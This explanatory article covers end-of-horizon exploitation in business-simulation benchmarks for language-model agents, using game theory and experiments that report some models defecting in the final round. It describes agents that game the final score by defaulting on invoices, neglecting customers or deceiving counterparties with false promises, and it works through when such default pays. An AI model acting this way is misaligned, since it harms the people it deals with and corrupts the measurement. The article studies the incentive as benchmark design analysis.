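# End-of-horizon exploitation: how agents behave when a fixed-length episode is scored only on its last day

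## What is a fixed-length episode with a score at the end?

End-of-horizon exploitation is behaviour late in a simulated run of known length that raises the score only because its costs fall after the scoring date or on somebody else. In most of these simulations, a language model runs a business, such as a shop or a software company, for a simulated year or so. It has tools for sending email, setting prices and paying bills, and its score is the money the business holds when the run ends. Lost customers and unpaid suppliers can't affect the business after that. An agent that understands this has a reason to act differently in the last week. Some of what it might then do, such as letting the shelves run empty, is sensible, but keeping a refund it owes a customer would be wrong in any business that stayed open.

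### The vending machine

This line of work began with *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), which gave a language model $500 and a vending machine with twelve slots to test whether it could stay coherent over a long stretch of simple work. The agent paid a fee of $2 a day, and a run ended early if it failed to pay for ten days in a row. It found wholesalers with a search engine and emailed them. Another language model wrote their replies using real information about each supplier. Each order specified the goods, the delivery address and an account to charge, and the goods arrived some days later. A formula simulated customer demand, with sales of an item falling as its price rose and varying with the weekday, month and weather.

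Vending-Bench 2, also by Andon Labs, is the clearest example of the setting. The agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for 365 simulated days, ordering from suppliers by email, stocking the machine, setting prices and paying daily fees. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects benchmark results, the second version added adversarial suppliers, late or failed deliveries, and customers who want refunds. The score is the money balance in dollars at the end of the year, averaged over five runs for each model. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could reach about $63,000. *CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) puts the average for Claude Fable 5, a recent model from Anthropic, at roughly $5,700.

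### The terms

This section uses terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards for its actions. The state is everything true of the simulated world at a given moment, including the bank balance, the stock in the machine, the deliveries in transit and each supplier's temperament. The agent sees only part of it. An action is anything the agent does, such as sending an email or changing a price. A policy is the rule that determines the agent's next action from what it has seen so far. With a language model, the policy is the model together with its prompt and tools. An episode is one complete run, and its horizon, written T, is the number of steps it lasts. For Vending-Bench 2, T is 365 when counted in days.

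A reward is a number that the environment issues after a step, and the return is the sum of the rewards over the episode, usually with later ones shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

G = r(1) + γ·r(2) + γ²·r(3) + … + γᵀ⁻¹·r(T)

With γ at 0.99, a dollar of reward one step later is worth 99 cents now. With a terminal reward, every term except the last is zero, so the return is γᵀ⁻¹ times the value of the final state. Every full run has the same length, so this factor is the same for all of them, about 0.026 at γ = 0.99 and T = 365. A policy that ends with $5,000 gets a return of about 129 and one that ends with $4,000 gets about 103, so discounting doesn't change their ranking. It therefore gives the agent no reason to prefer money early in the year over money late in it, as long as both are in the account on the last day. It also doesn't make the agent value day 366, because the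 sum contains no reward for that day.

Shi, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *MerchantBench*, write such a business down exactly. An agent runs an online store for a year of 8,760 hourly steps and may act at every twelfth. The store is a partially observable Markov decision process, which means that the next state depends on the present state and action alone, and that the agent has to work from incomplete observations of it. All intermediate rewards are zero. The objective is the expected value of

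R = B + D + I + Q

where B is the cash balance at the end, D a security deposit, I funds in transit and Q money that customers still owe. A policy is better than another exactly when it makes this expectation larger. Honesty towards customers enters the objective only through its effect on those four amounts.

Sutton and Barto's standard textbook divides tasks into episodic ones, which have a terminal state, and continuing ones, which do not. *E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen et al., 2026) classes running a business as a continuing task, since there is no goal whose completion would finish the job. Its simulation nevertheless stops after 365 days and counts the assets. The agent is told that it is running an ongoing business but is scored as if the business will cease to exist on a date fixed in advance, and this mismatch creates the incentive to exploit the end.

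### Testing, training and the appeal of one number

The same simulator can be used to test a model or to train it. In a test, the model's weights, the numbers set by training, stay fixed, and the score only records how well the model did. In training, the model plays many episodes, and a learning algorithm adjusts the weights so that the actions in high-scoring runs become more likely. Builders have presented the business simulations discussed here chiefly as tests or research platforms, but nothing about their format prevents their use in training. A trick in the last week of an episode distorts the measurement in a test, while in training the algorithm rewards the trick, because the reward depends only on the final balance and not on how the agent reached it.

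Benchmark builders have decent reasons for wanting one final number. A ledger can supply it without a human or a language model as judge, and the agent is free to find its own strategy. Builders can also compare language models with other methods, such as fixed rules. In Chen and colleagues' CEO-Bench, where an agent runs a fictional software company for 500 days, a simple fixed rule ended with $15.76 million, more than any model they tried.

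Scoring only at the end also avoids penalizing an agent for investments that take time to pay off. In CEO-Bench, the best run of Claude Fable 5 started with $1 million, fell to about $626,000 by day 30 as the agent spent money on advertising and product development, and finished with $12.6 million. A score taken on day 30 would have penalized the agent for good decisions. The final balance rewards investments only if they have time to pay off before the episode ends, so it does not reward those made near the end.

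A single score can also leave out a lot about how an agent performed. Fan and colleagues score six abilities in addition to year-end assets, and the model that earned the most, GPT-5.6 Sol, ranked 16th of 18 at avoiding fraudulent suppliers.

### What the final number counts

Simulations differ in what they count as "money at the end". *CEO Arena* (Yan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) has eight firms compete in one market and includes each firm's leftover stock in its score, valued at a liquidation price. *CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026) simulates a coffee supply chain of farmers, roasters and retailers, each run by a language model, and scores net income under ordinary accounting rules. *Factory-simulator* (Wodecki, Godlewski and Chojna, 2026) models an electronics factory and includes unpaid customer invoices in its profit figure. The table compares these conventions with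 the others.

| Environment | Length of an episode | What the agent has to go on about the end | What the score counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vending-Bench, Backlund and Petersson | 2,000 messages; the number of days varies | No fixed last day exists | Cash, including cash in the machine, plus unsold stock at wholesale price | Goods on order, supplier relations |
| Vending-Bench 2, Epoch AI | 365 days | Absent from Epoch AI's summary | Money balance | Unsold stock, refunds still owed, supplier relations |
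| CEO-Bench, Chen and colleagues | 500 days | Enough for one agent to forecast its cash through the final week | Cash | Customer base, reputation, product quality, unfinished research |
| CEO Arena, Yan and colleagues | 500 days | The days remaining, in the data the agent can query | Cash plus stock at liquidation prices, less starting value | Capacity, knowledge, goodwill, unfinished projects |
| E-Commerce Bench, Fan and colleagues | 365 days | A brief to end the year with as much money as possible | Total assets | Six abilities with scores of their own, among them solvency and fraud avoidance |
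| MerchantBench, Shi and colleagues | 365 days, then settlement of open orders | The simulated time, at each decision | Cash, security deposit, funds in transit, receivables | Store rating, product listings |
| CoffeeBench, Sugiura and colleagues | 90 days | The prompt gives day 0 to day 89 | Net income, after closing write-downs of stock and bad debts | Goodwill, capacity bought but not yet used |
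| Factory-simulator, Wodecki and colleagues | 52 periods in the supplied scenarios | Up to the researcher, who controls disclosure | Change in cash, receivables at face value, warehouse stock at salvage value | Work in progress, goods in transit, undelivered orders |

These choices, such as how to value leftover goods, determine what an agent gains by acting late. In one of the small factories that Wodecki and colleagues use as examples, a computer monitor sells for 50 and has a salvage value of 2. Under their profit formula, a monitor that leaves the factory in the final period adds 50, even if the customer hasn't paid yet. A monitor still in the warehouse adds 2, and one still in production adds nothing. This gives a controller a strong incentive to ship whatever it can before the episode is scored.

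Suppose an agent owes a supplier $500 on the last morning and has the money. If the score is the bank balance, paying the bill lowers the score by $500, while leaving it unpaid doesn't lower it unless the simulator applies a penalty that same day.

Leaving invoices unpaid doesn't raise the score in CoffeeBench, because net income depends on when goods change hands and what they cost, not on when the buyer pays. Paying late loses money, since an overdue invoice accrues a fee of 0.1 per cent a day, about seven times the interest the same cash earns. If the score were the final bank balance, an agent could raise it by not paying, because the credit terms are long compared with the episode. A buyer may agree to pay after as many as 90 days in a 90-day episode, and the simulator seizes cash for an unpaid invoice only when it is more than 30 days overdue. On the usual 30-day terms, an invoice issued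 after about day 30 would not reach forced collection before the episode ended.

MerchantBench instead handles unfinished orders with a run-off period, extra time when consequences still count although the agent can no longer act. After the agent's last decision, new orders stop but open ones continue to settlement, so a refund in the following weeks still reduces the score. The damage to the store's rating does not reduce it, because no new customers will see the rating.

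An agent's knowledge of the end date matters as much as the scoring rule, because an agent can't exploit a date it doesn't know about. The original Vending-Bench had no fixed end date. Backlund and Petersson capped messages, and the number of days depended on which tools the agent used. CEO Arena is at the other extreme. Its prompt includes an instruction to compare an investment's payback with the days remaining, and a statement that projects, knowledge and capacity have no separate value in the final score. An agent that stops investing near day 500 in CEO Arena is following instructions, so we can infer little about its character from that behavior.

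### Four kinds of late behaviour

The mildest thing an agent can do near the end is wind down, which means it stops investing and sells off stock without wronging anyone. In CEO Arena, a research project takes a median of 45 to 150 days depending on its size, so even the smallest project started on day 460 will more likely than not be unfinished when the score is taken. In CoffeeBench, a roaster can buy extra capacity for $2,500, which becomes available three days later. If the roaster buys it on day 86, it opens on day 89, the last day of the run. The beans roasted that day come out after the run ends, and the closing rules value them at cost or less, so the roaster doesn't recover the $2,500.

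Declining such purchases is good management when the end is real. A seasonal stall, a shop whose lease is running out and a project with a fixed term all do the same, and no owner wants a full storeroom on closing day. But if the simulation is meant to show how an agent would run a lasting business, the fixed end is a flaw in the test. The agent may wind down competently, but its last weeks are poor evidence of how it would run a firm that kept going.

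Running down relationships goes further, because the agent lets something decay that other people rely on. Without breaking any contract, it cuts customer support, allows quality to slip or squeezes a supplier it will not need again. In CEO-Bench, for example, customers pay every 30 days, and a customer who no longer finds the product worth its price cancels on a billing day. After a customer's last payment within the 500 days, worse service can no longer reduce the subscription money the company collects from that customer. It can still hurt the firm's reputation, but reputation affects final cash only through customers who have yet to sign up and pay. This behavior can be hard to distinguish from wind-down, since a cut in the support budget may be thrift if few customers are left and neglect if there are many. A fair test is whether somebody who dealt with the firm in good faith ends up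 worse off than they had reason to expect.

Default means leaving an obligation unmet, such as an invoice, a promised refund or goods that a customer has paid for. An agent can default only in a simulator that lets it owe something, and not all do. CEO Arena has no financing, so the most obvious form of default cannot occur there. Where debts exist, whether defaulting raises the score depends on how the score is calculated, as in the example of the $500 bill.

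Finally, deception is trying to gain by making a counterparty believe something false. A counterparty is anyone the agent deals with, such as a supplier, customer, lender or rival. An agent might win a discount by promising large orders next year when it knows the episode will end before then. Chen and colleagues point to this kind of weakness in the Vending-Bench simulations, where the language model that plays the supplier can reward unrealistic promises. A promise that is false from the start is deception when the agent makes it and default when it falls due, but a short run may end before the due date.

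Deception also differs from the others in that it isn't tied to a particular time in the episode. An agent may lie on day 10 because lying helps it then. In CoffeeBench, some pairs of firms traded goods in circles to inflate their sales, and Sugiura and colleagues were studying a revenue target as the cause. A lie on day 360 is therefore weak evidence of end-of-horizon exploitation by itself. The evidence is much stronger if lies become more frequent as the end approaches, or if their timing shifts when the experimenter moves the end. The same caution applies less strongly to default and neglected customers, since both become more tempting as the time for retaliation runs out.

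## Why does a known end date make late betrayal pay?

When a business will close on a known date, assets that the score leaves out, such as loyal customers and half-finished research, lose their value to the agent running it as the date approaches. Suppliers and customers also lose leverage over the agent, because the worst most of them can do is refuse future business. Both effects follow from reasoning backward from the last day.

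### Goodwill and research lose their worth

Write F(s) for the score of a final state s, and V_t(s) for the highest expected score that an agent can still reach from state s on day t. At the end nothing remains to decide, so

V_T(s) = F(s)

On any earlier day the agent picks the action a that leads, on average, to the most valuable state the next day:

V_t(s) = max over a of E[ V_{t+1}(s′) | s, a ]

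Here s′ is the next day's state, and E averages over chance events, such as the weather or a late delivery. This is the Bellman recursion for a finite horizon, which gives V_{T−1} from V_T, then V_{T−2} from V_{T−1}, and so on back to the first day. De Asis, Chan and colleagues (2019) use a similar recursion in *Fixed-Horizon Temporal Difference Methods for Stable Reinforcement Learning*, for tasks with a reward at every step. The value of a state with h steps left is the next reward plus γ times the value of the following state with h − 1 steps left, and every state is worth zero when no steps are left. They note that the best action in a given state can change with the horizon.

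Every value in the recursion comes from F. If F counts only cash, two final states with the same cash have the same value, even if one business has a thousand loyal customers and the other has none.

To see how goodwill declines, take a customer who brings in a profit of $1 a day and has a 1 per cent chance of leaving for good after each payment. With n days left, that customer will bring in on average

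1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … + 0.99ⁿ⁻¹ = 100 × (1 − 0.99ⁿ) dollars

A research project might take 60 days and then add $100 a day to profit. An agent that starts it with n days left earns 100 × (n − 60) dollars, or nothing if n is 60 or less.

| Days left | Worth of the customer | Worth of starting the project |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | $95.10 | $24,000 |
| 100 | $63.40 | $4,000 |
| 30 | $26.03 | $0 |
| 5 | $4.90 | $0 |
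| 1 | $1.00 | $0 |
| 0 | $0 | $0 |

In a business with no end date, the customer would be worth $100 on each of these days. The agent should be willing to spend $20 to keep the customer when 23 days remain, but not when 22 remain. Research loses its value earlier, when 60 days remain.

The survival of the business is also an asset, and its value falls in the same way as the end date approaches. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a car stuck behind a slow queue. Staying in the queue has a 50 per cent chance of moving the car forward one place. Overtaking has an 80 per cent chance, but carries a 10 per cent risk of a collision that ends the episode. The only reward is for reaching the exit. A car one place from the exit with plenty of time should wait, because it will almost certainly get there. With a single step left it should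 overtake, since a crash would only end an episode that is about to end anyway. A trained agent given the remaining time learned to adjust its risks in this way. Similarly, an agent running a simulated business loses little by risking bankruptcy late in the year.

Pardo and colleagues also give an example that may be the smallest possible case of end-of-horizon exploitation. An agent starts in state A, where it can stay for no reward or jump to state B for a reward of 1. It can't leave B, and it loses 1 for each further step it spends there. With one step left, jumping earns 1 and staying earns 0, so the agent should jump. With two steps left, jumping earns 1 and then loses 1, for a total of 0, while staying lets the agent jump on the next step and earn 1. The best plan is therefore to stay until the last step and then jump, because the episode ends before any penalty. An agent that can't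 tell how much time remains can't carry out this plan, and the best it can do is stay in A.

### The $400 invoice

A supplier's trust is an asset of the same sort. Suppose a supplier delivers goods on credit every week and then sends an invoice for $400. By then the agent has sold the goods for $450, so it makes $50 in a week when it pays. If it doesn't pay, it also keeps the $400, but the supplier never delivers again. The score is the agent's cash at the end, and unpaid debts don't reduce it.

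Let W(n) be the most the agent can still gain when it has an invoice in front of it and n invoices remain, including this one. Gains count from the cash it would have after paying the present invoice. In the last week, paying brings nothing further and not paying keeps $400:

W(1) = max(0, 400) = 400

One week earlier, not paying again keeps $400 but ends the trade. Paying brings another week's trade, worth $50, and then the chance to keep the last $400:

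W(2) = max(400, 50 + 400) = 450

With three invoices left, paying the first two and skipping the last yields 500, while skipping the first yields 400. In general, the best total with n invoices left is W(n) = 400 + 50(n − 1). The best plan is to pay every invoice except the last.

Over a 52-week year, an agent that always pays makes $2,600 from this supplier. An agent that defaults makes $450 if it does so in the first week, $1,700 in week 26, and $3,000 in the last week. Waiting costs the agent nothing, because there will be another $400 to keep in the final week, and each week of waiting adds $50. An observer who watched only the first 51 weeks could not tell an agent that defaults in the last week from an honest one.

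Even if the last invoice were for only $1, the agent would gain by leaving it unpaid. A designer can't remove this incentive by making the trade more profitable, because in the last week there is no later trade to lose.

### The cut-off creates the incentive

Late betrayal can pay even without a terminal reward. Suppose the simulator instead rewards the agent each week with the change in its cash. The 52 weekly rewards add up to the final balance minus the starting balance, so each plan earns the same total as before. Leaving the last invoice unpaid still adds $400, now as part of the reward for week 52.

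Adding a run-off period like MerchantBench's would keep the single late reward but delay the cut-off long enough for the supplier to collect what it is owed. The agent would then lose the $400 it kept, plus any late fee, so defaulting would gain it nothing, although the reward would come even later than before. If there were no last week, the lost trade alone would outweigh the $400 after eight weeks, provided the agent valued later money about as much as present money.

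Pardo and colleagues found evidence for the same point in experiments with Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that earns rewards as it goes. When they gave the learning algorithm a fixed time limit and showed it the time remaining, the robot learned to jump forward efficiently and then throw itself forward at the end, in what they call a "photo finish". It would have fallen over if the simulation had continued. In another run, they trained the robot on episodes of only 200 steps but bootstrapped at the limit, adding a learned estimate of the reward still to come from the last state. That robot learned to hop for at least a million steps, or two hours.

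Rewards came at every step in both cases, so late rewards can't explain the dive. The comparison is imperfect because only the diving robot had a countdown among its inputs. Late rewards do make it hard for a learning algorithm to work out which of many earlier actions earned them, but that is a separate problem.

### When the supplier can see the end too

So far the supplier has delivered as long as the agent has paid. Suppose instead that it knows the end date and can do the calculation above. It foresees that the agent won't pay in week 52, so it refuses credit for that week. The week-51 invoice is then the last one. Paying it would bring no further deliveries and the agent would keep $400 by not paying, so it would default in week 51. The supplier foresees this too and refuses credit for week 51, which makes week 50 the last. The same reasoning applies to each earlier week back to week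 1, so the supplier never extends credit. The agent makes nothing from this supplier, when it could have made $2,600 by committing itself to pay.

This conclusion assumes that the supplier sells only on credit. Suppose it also sells for cash on delivery, which leaves the agent the same $50 a week, and refuses even cash sales to anyone who has defaulted. An agent that defaults with k weeks left then loses $50 for each of those weeks, which totals more than $400 if k is at least 9. The supplier can therefore safely give credit through week 43 and ask for cash after that, but only if the agent believes the threat to refuse cash sales. A supplier that profits from cash sales has no reason to refuse them to a defaulter in week 52 or, by the same induction, in any earlier week. If the agent knows this, the threat doesn't deter it from defaulting, and the supplier again can't safely give credit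 in any week.

Game theorists know this argument from the prisoner's dilemma. Two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 1.5 and the other loses 1. Defecting scores more whatever the other player does. If they play a known number of rounds and see each other's past moves, both defect in the last round because nothing follows it. In the round before, neither can affect the last round, so both defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every round back to the first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* states the result in terms of subgame-perfect equilibrium, a pair of plans in which each is a best reply to the other from every point the game could reach. For a fixed, known number of rounds, the only such pair has both players defect every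 time. Over 52 rounds, each player gets 0 instead of the 52 they would get by cooperating throughout.

With trade credit, the supplier delivers before the agent decides whether to pay, so the players move in turn. The encyclopedia calls a single round of this kind the farmer's dilemma, after a passage in which David Hume describes two neighbours whose corn ripens on different days. Whoever helps first can't count on getting help back, so neither helps and both lose their harvests. Taking turns doesn't solve the problem, because the first mover can foresee what the second will do.

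Reputation with third parties doesn't prevent late betrayal either. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a donation game in which one player can give up an amount c so that another gains a larger amount b. Partners change every round, and in one version everyone sees all past actions. If the number of rounds is finite and known, the only subgame-perfect equilibrium is still never to give. If there is no last round, giving can persist when the discount factor is at least c/b, because players can refuse to help anyone who has ever refused. In a simulated market, supplier reviews or a shared blacklist therefore can't deter a buyer from cheating in the last week, when a good reputation has no further use.

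Many simulated suppliers, though, can't foresee the end. A supplier that follows a fixed rule offers credit on the same terms in week 52 as in week 2. A language model that writes the supplier's emails without knowing when the episode stops may do the same. The agent then faces a planning problem rather than a strategic opponent. *Pure Strategy Best Responses to Mixed Strategies in Repeated Games* (Wang and Lin, 2019) shows that finding the best reply to an opponent whose choices depend in a fixed way on the previous few rounds is a Markov decision problem, which a Bellman recursion can solve. The paper's games have no last round, but adding one only requires the state to include the number of rounds left. Since the supplier doesn't anticipate the end, cooperation doesn't unravel, and the agent's best plan is still to pay every invoice but the last.

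The exploit is therefore profitable because the supplier lacks foresight. A supplier with perfect foresight would give the agent no credit to abuse. When the agent should default also depends on how the supplier responds. Wang and Lin show that an agent has no reason to cooperate with an opponent that ignores past behaviour. If a simulated supplier ships goods whether or not the agent paid last time, the best plan is to default from the first week, regardless of the end date.

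### Objections to full unravelling

People who play long games of known length mostly cooperate until near the end, even though reasoning backward from the last round implies that they should defect from the first. In 1978 the economist Reinhard Selten illustrated this conflict with the chain-store paradox. A chain has branches in 20 towns and faces one possible competitor in each. The competitors decide in turn whether to enter. If one stays out, the chain earns 5 in that town. If one enters, the chain can share the market and earn 2, or start a price war and earn 0. In the last town, a price war would cost the chain 2 and deter nobody, so it shares. The 20th competitor will therefore enter whatever happened earlier, so the chain has no reason to fight the 19th either. The same reasoning extends back to the first town, so all 20 enter and the chain earns 40.

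A chain that fought early entrants would probably do better. If it fought the first three, deterred the next fourteen, and shared the market with the last three, it would earn 76. Selten thought that well-informed players would act like this and ignore the induction. Trockel (1986) describes the dispute as being about whether the threat to fight is credible. Selten argued that people make decisions at several levels, so they can understand the rational solution and still not act on it. He did not claim to have found a faulty step in the reasoning. If he was right, the paradox is mainly about human psychology and gives little assurance about an agent that reasons differently from people.

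In 1981, Rosenthal proposed that players assign probabilities to every later choice in the game and work backward from those, instead of relying on the certainty that the induction needs. Suppose the goods behind each $400 invoice cost the supplier $300. If the agent pays, the supplier gains $100, and if not, it loses $300. Even in week 52, the supplier should deliver if it thinks the chance of payment is above 75 per cent. A supplier used to honest customers might well think so, and would then keep extending credit to the end. But an agent that only wants the highest score will exploit this by taking the last delivery and not paying.

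### A little doubt can sustain cooperation

A much smaller doubt can have a large effect when the game is long. In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) suppose that one player, Column, believes there is a small probability δ that the other, Row, can only play tit-for-tat. Otherwise, Row maximizes its own payoff. A tit-for-tat player cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move.

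If Row ever departs from tit-for-tat, Column learns that Row is the ordinary kind, the usual induction applies, and both get 0 from then on. An ordinary Row that defects early therefore gains at most 1.5, once. If Row instead imitates tit-for-tat, Column can cooperate until Row defects and then defect for good. Column would earn 1 in each of the n remaining rounds against a true tit-for-tat player and lose at most 1 against an imitator. If δ is the probability that Row is a true tit-for-tat player, Column can therefore expect at least δn − 1 from the rest of the game. Row copies Column's moves, so it ends up within 2.5 of whatever Column earns. With enough rounds left, imitation is worth more to Row than 1.5, so an ordinary Row behaves exactly like a tit-for-tat player.

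Kreps and colleagues prove that the number of rounds with any defection has a limit that depends on δ and the payoffs, but not on the length of the game. If we set aside equilibria that another equilibrium would improve on for both players, all defection falls within the last

1 + (2a − 4b + 2δ)/δ

rounds, where a is what a lone defector gets and b is what the victim gets. With a = 1.5, b = −1 and a 10 per cent chance of tit-for-tat, that is 73 rounds. In a game of 365 rounds the players would cooperate for at least the first 292. In a game of 52 rounds, the formula guarantees nothing. The true number may be much smaller, since Kreps and colleagues say that their bounds are loose. When Column is certain that Row plays tit-for-tat, the formula allows defection in the last 10 rounds, but Column should defect only in the very last. That is the same plan as paying every invoice but the last to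 a supplier that can't foresee the end.

The kind of doubt matters. If Column suspects that Row might enjoy mutual cooperation, but Row has no such suspicion about Column, defection in every round remains the only equilibrium. If both players have this suspicion, they can cooperate until the last few rounds in one equilibrium, but other equilibria have no long cooperation. Doubt about the length of the game can also make cooperation possible. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* proves that a very small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds is enough. Common knowledge means that both players know the number, both know that both know it, and so on without end.

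These results give less reason to expect early defection, but they don't rule out default on the last invoice. A buyer who plans to default has good reason to pay promptly for most of the year, so that the supplier keeps believing the buyer may be someone who always pays. Betrayal would therefore come late, because in the final round an ordinary player has no further use for a good reputation and defects.

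### What should a player infer from a surprise?

Another objection is to the logic of the induction itself, which relies on what players would do at every point in the game, including points they would never reach if they followed it. If the theory recommends defecting at once but a player has cooperated ten times in a row, it is unclear why the opponent should still expect that player to follow the theory in round 11.

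Asheim and Brunnschweiler (2022), in *Epistemic foundation of the backward induction paradox*, set out the problem in a three-move game. Payoffs are for player 1 first and player 2 second:

- Player 1 can stop, for (2, 0), or continue.
- Player 2 can then stop, for (1, 3), or continue.
- Player 1 can then take the selfish option, for (4, 2), or the generous one, for (3, 5).

Working backward, player 1 would be selfish at the end, for a payoff of 4 instead of 3. Player 2 would therefore stop before then, to get 3 instead of 2, so player 1 does best to stop immediately and get 2 instead of 1. But if player 1 continues, player 2 knows that player 1 has already broken with this reasoning and might do so again. Let p be the chance that player 1 will be generous at the end. Continuing is worth 5p + 2(1 − p) to player 2, which is at least 3 when p is one third or more. Player 1 can anticipate that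 continuing may lead player 2 to continue too. If the chance of that is at least one third, player 1 does no worse on average by continuing than by stopping.

The objection depends on someone moving more than once. Asheim and Brunnschweiler also consider a version in which a third person, with player 1's payoffs, makes the final choice. If player 2 treats player 1 and the third person as independent, player 2 learns nothing about the final choice from player 1's surprising move. The induction then holds, and player 1 stops. In a business simulation, a supplier that meets each buyer only once has no past payments from that buyer to learn from, unlike one that deals with the same buyer every week.

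Defenders of the induction have two main replies. The first is a proof by the game theorist Robert Aumann that common knowledge of rationality implies the backward-induction outcome in games with a unique subgame-perfect equilibrium. Lindgren and Verendel (2013), in *Evolutionary Exploration of the Finitely Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, cite this result but point out that it gives a player no firm guidance once the opponent has left the predicted path. Critics go further and call the induction's assumptions implausible, if not incoherent, as Rabinowicz (2000) reports in *Backward induction in games*. The second reply weakens the assumptions. Philip Pettit and Robert Sugden had objected that players aren't entitled to believe they will be rational in later rounds. *Decision-making and the backward induction argument* (1999) offers a version that requires only that players do not believe they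 will be irrational, and concludes that two initially rational players would decide to defect throughout.

The critics' argument about early rounds seems stronger to me, because no initial assumption about rationality settles what a player should believe after seeing it violated. In the last round, however, a player doesn't need to infer anything about the opponent, because defecting scores higher whatever the opponent does.

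Agents might also come to defect late without reasoning about it. Lindgren and Verendel simulate a population in which strategies with above-average scores become more common and random mutation keeps bringing back the others. Some strategies cooperate up to a certain round and then defect, and each of these loses out to one that stops cooperating a round earlier. With only such strategies present and little mutation, the population settles close to constant defection. When Lindgren and Verendel add strategies that try to restart cooperation after a bad first round, and others that respond to the attempt, the population often cycles instead. *The evolution of cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma* (Nachbar, 1989) finds in a related simulation that players eventually exploit cooperation until it dies out. Partial cooperation can flourish for long periods first, and someone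 who stopped watching during one of them could easily mistake it for the final outcome.

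## Do people and language models turn on each other in a known last round?

People mostly do. In laboratory games with a known number of rounds, players with some practice cooperate for most of the game, then defect shortly before it ends. Language models vary much more. Some cooperate in most of the first nine rounds and almost never in the tenth, some defect from the start, and a few cooperate about as often in the last round as in the one before.

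### People defect late, and earlier with practice

In *End Behavior in Sequences of Finite Prisoner's Dilemma Supergames*, Selten and Stoecker (1986) had 35 people play 25 prisoner's dilemma games of ten rounds, each against a new, anonymous opponent so that nobody could punish a player for what they did in an earlier game. Experienced players typically cooperated until shortly before the end, although backward induction predicts defection from the first round.

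In earlier experiments, usually only 10 to 20 per cent of people still cooperated in the final round, according to Affonso (2026) in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*. When people play the prisoner's dilemma only once, about 37 per cent cooperate, according to a meta-analysis that Affonso cites. The last round of a long game has the same incentives as a single game, since nothing follows either of them, so the lower figure needs some other explanation. People who would cooperate with a cooperative partner may have learned to expect betrayal at the end, and defect to protect themselves. But the experiments used different payoffs, so the two figures are only roughly comparable.

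Early experiments gave conflicting results on how practice affects cooperation. Selten and Stoecker found that cooperation broke down in earlier rounds as players gained experience, while Andreoni and Miller found in 1993 that the first defection came later. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2018) investigated this conflict in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, using a meta-analysis and a new experiment. They identified seven earlier studies that met their criteria and obtained the data from five. In the new experiment, more than 200 students played 20 to 30 games each. Many settled on a threshold rule, cooperating for as long as the other player did, up to a chosen round, and defecting after that. With experience, they slowly moved the chosen round towards the start of the game.

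The two older findings can both be true. Suppose half the pairs in a group first defect in round 1 and the other half in round 9. If all of them learn to first defect in round 8, the average first defection moves from round 5 to round 8, even though the pairs that were already cooperating now defect sooner. Embrey and colleagues conclude that cooperation would eventually unravel completely, but too slowly to observe in a laboratory session.

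### Twenty-five models over ten rounds

Affonso ran the largest of these experiments on language models, with 25 models from seven developers. Each prompt gave the rules, the full history of play, the current round number and the total number of rounds. Affonso labeled the options with neutral letters such as J and F so that words like "betray" couldn't influence the choice.

In the basic prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. Against a tit-for-tat opponent, a player who cooperates in all ten rounds earns 30 points, and one who defects only in the last round earns 32. Defecting from round 9 earns 30 again, because the opponent retaliates in round 10, and defecting from the start earns 14. As with the $400 invoices, the best plan against such an opponent is to cooperate until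 the last round and then defect.

The table shows how often, in per cent, nine of the models cooperated. The first column of figures is the average of Affonso's results for rounds 1 to 8.

| Model | Rounds 1–8 | Round 9 | Round 10 | Type, by Affonso's cut-offs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 75.3 | 55.6 | 56.9 | Terminal cooperator |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 72.9 | 64.8 | 56.3 | Terminal cooperator |
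| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.9 | 58.9 | 58.9 | Terminal cooperator |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74.6 | 60.9 | 32.2 | None |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63.5 | 54.1 | 0.0 | Strategic exploiter |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.8 | 30.4 | 0.0 | None |
| GPT-4.1 | 61.1 | 47.1 | 1.5 | None |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9.6 | 5.5 | 1.0 | Unconditional defector |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.6 | 1.3 | 0.5 | Unconditional defector |

A terminal cooperator cooperates more than half the time in round 10. A strategic exploiter cooperates more than half the time in round 9 but less than 10 per cent of the time in round 10, and an unconditional defector stays below 20 per cent throughout. Three of the nine models fit none of these categories. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro almost completely stopped cooperating in round 10, and fail to qualify as strategic exploiters only because they cooperated too little in round 9. Claude Sonnet 4.5 cooperated about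 half as often in round 10 as in round 9, so the persistent cooperation that Affonso attributes to Anthropic's frontier models holds for three of the four.

The change from round 9 to round 10 is a better sign of an end effect than the gap between round 10 and the earlier average. Claude Opus 4.6's cooperation rate in round 10 was 18 points below its average for the first eight rounds, but no lower than in round 9. It had cooperated in every opening round, which raised the average, and then cooperated less as the games went on. Gemini 3 Pro's rate declined in the same way until round 9, then fell 54 points in round 10.

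The figure of 57 per cent also depends on the opponents. Affonso had the 16 cheaper models play both each other and simple scripts, but the nine frontier models, including all four Claude models in the table, played only scripts. Some scripts always cooperate, others always defect or choose at random, and several copy or punish the other player's last move. Over all rounds, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8 per cent of the time after its opponent had cooperated and 4.5 per cent of the time after a defection. It may therefore have cooperated in round 10 with nearly every opponent that had just cooperated and with almost none of the others. If so, it would have defected against a cooperative partner much less often than 57 per cent suggests.

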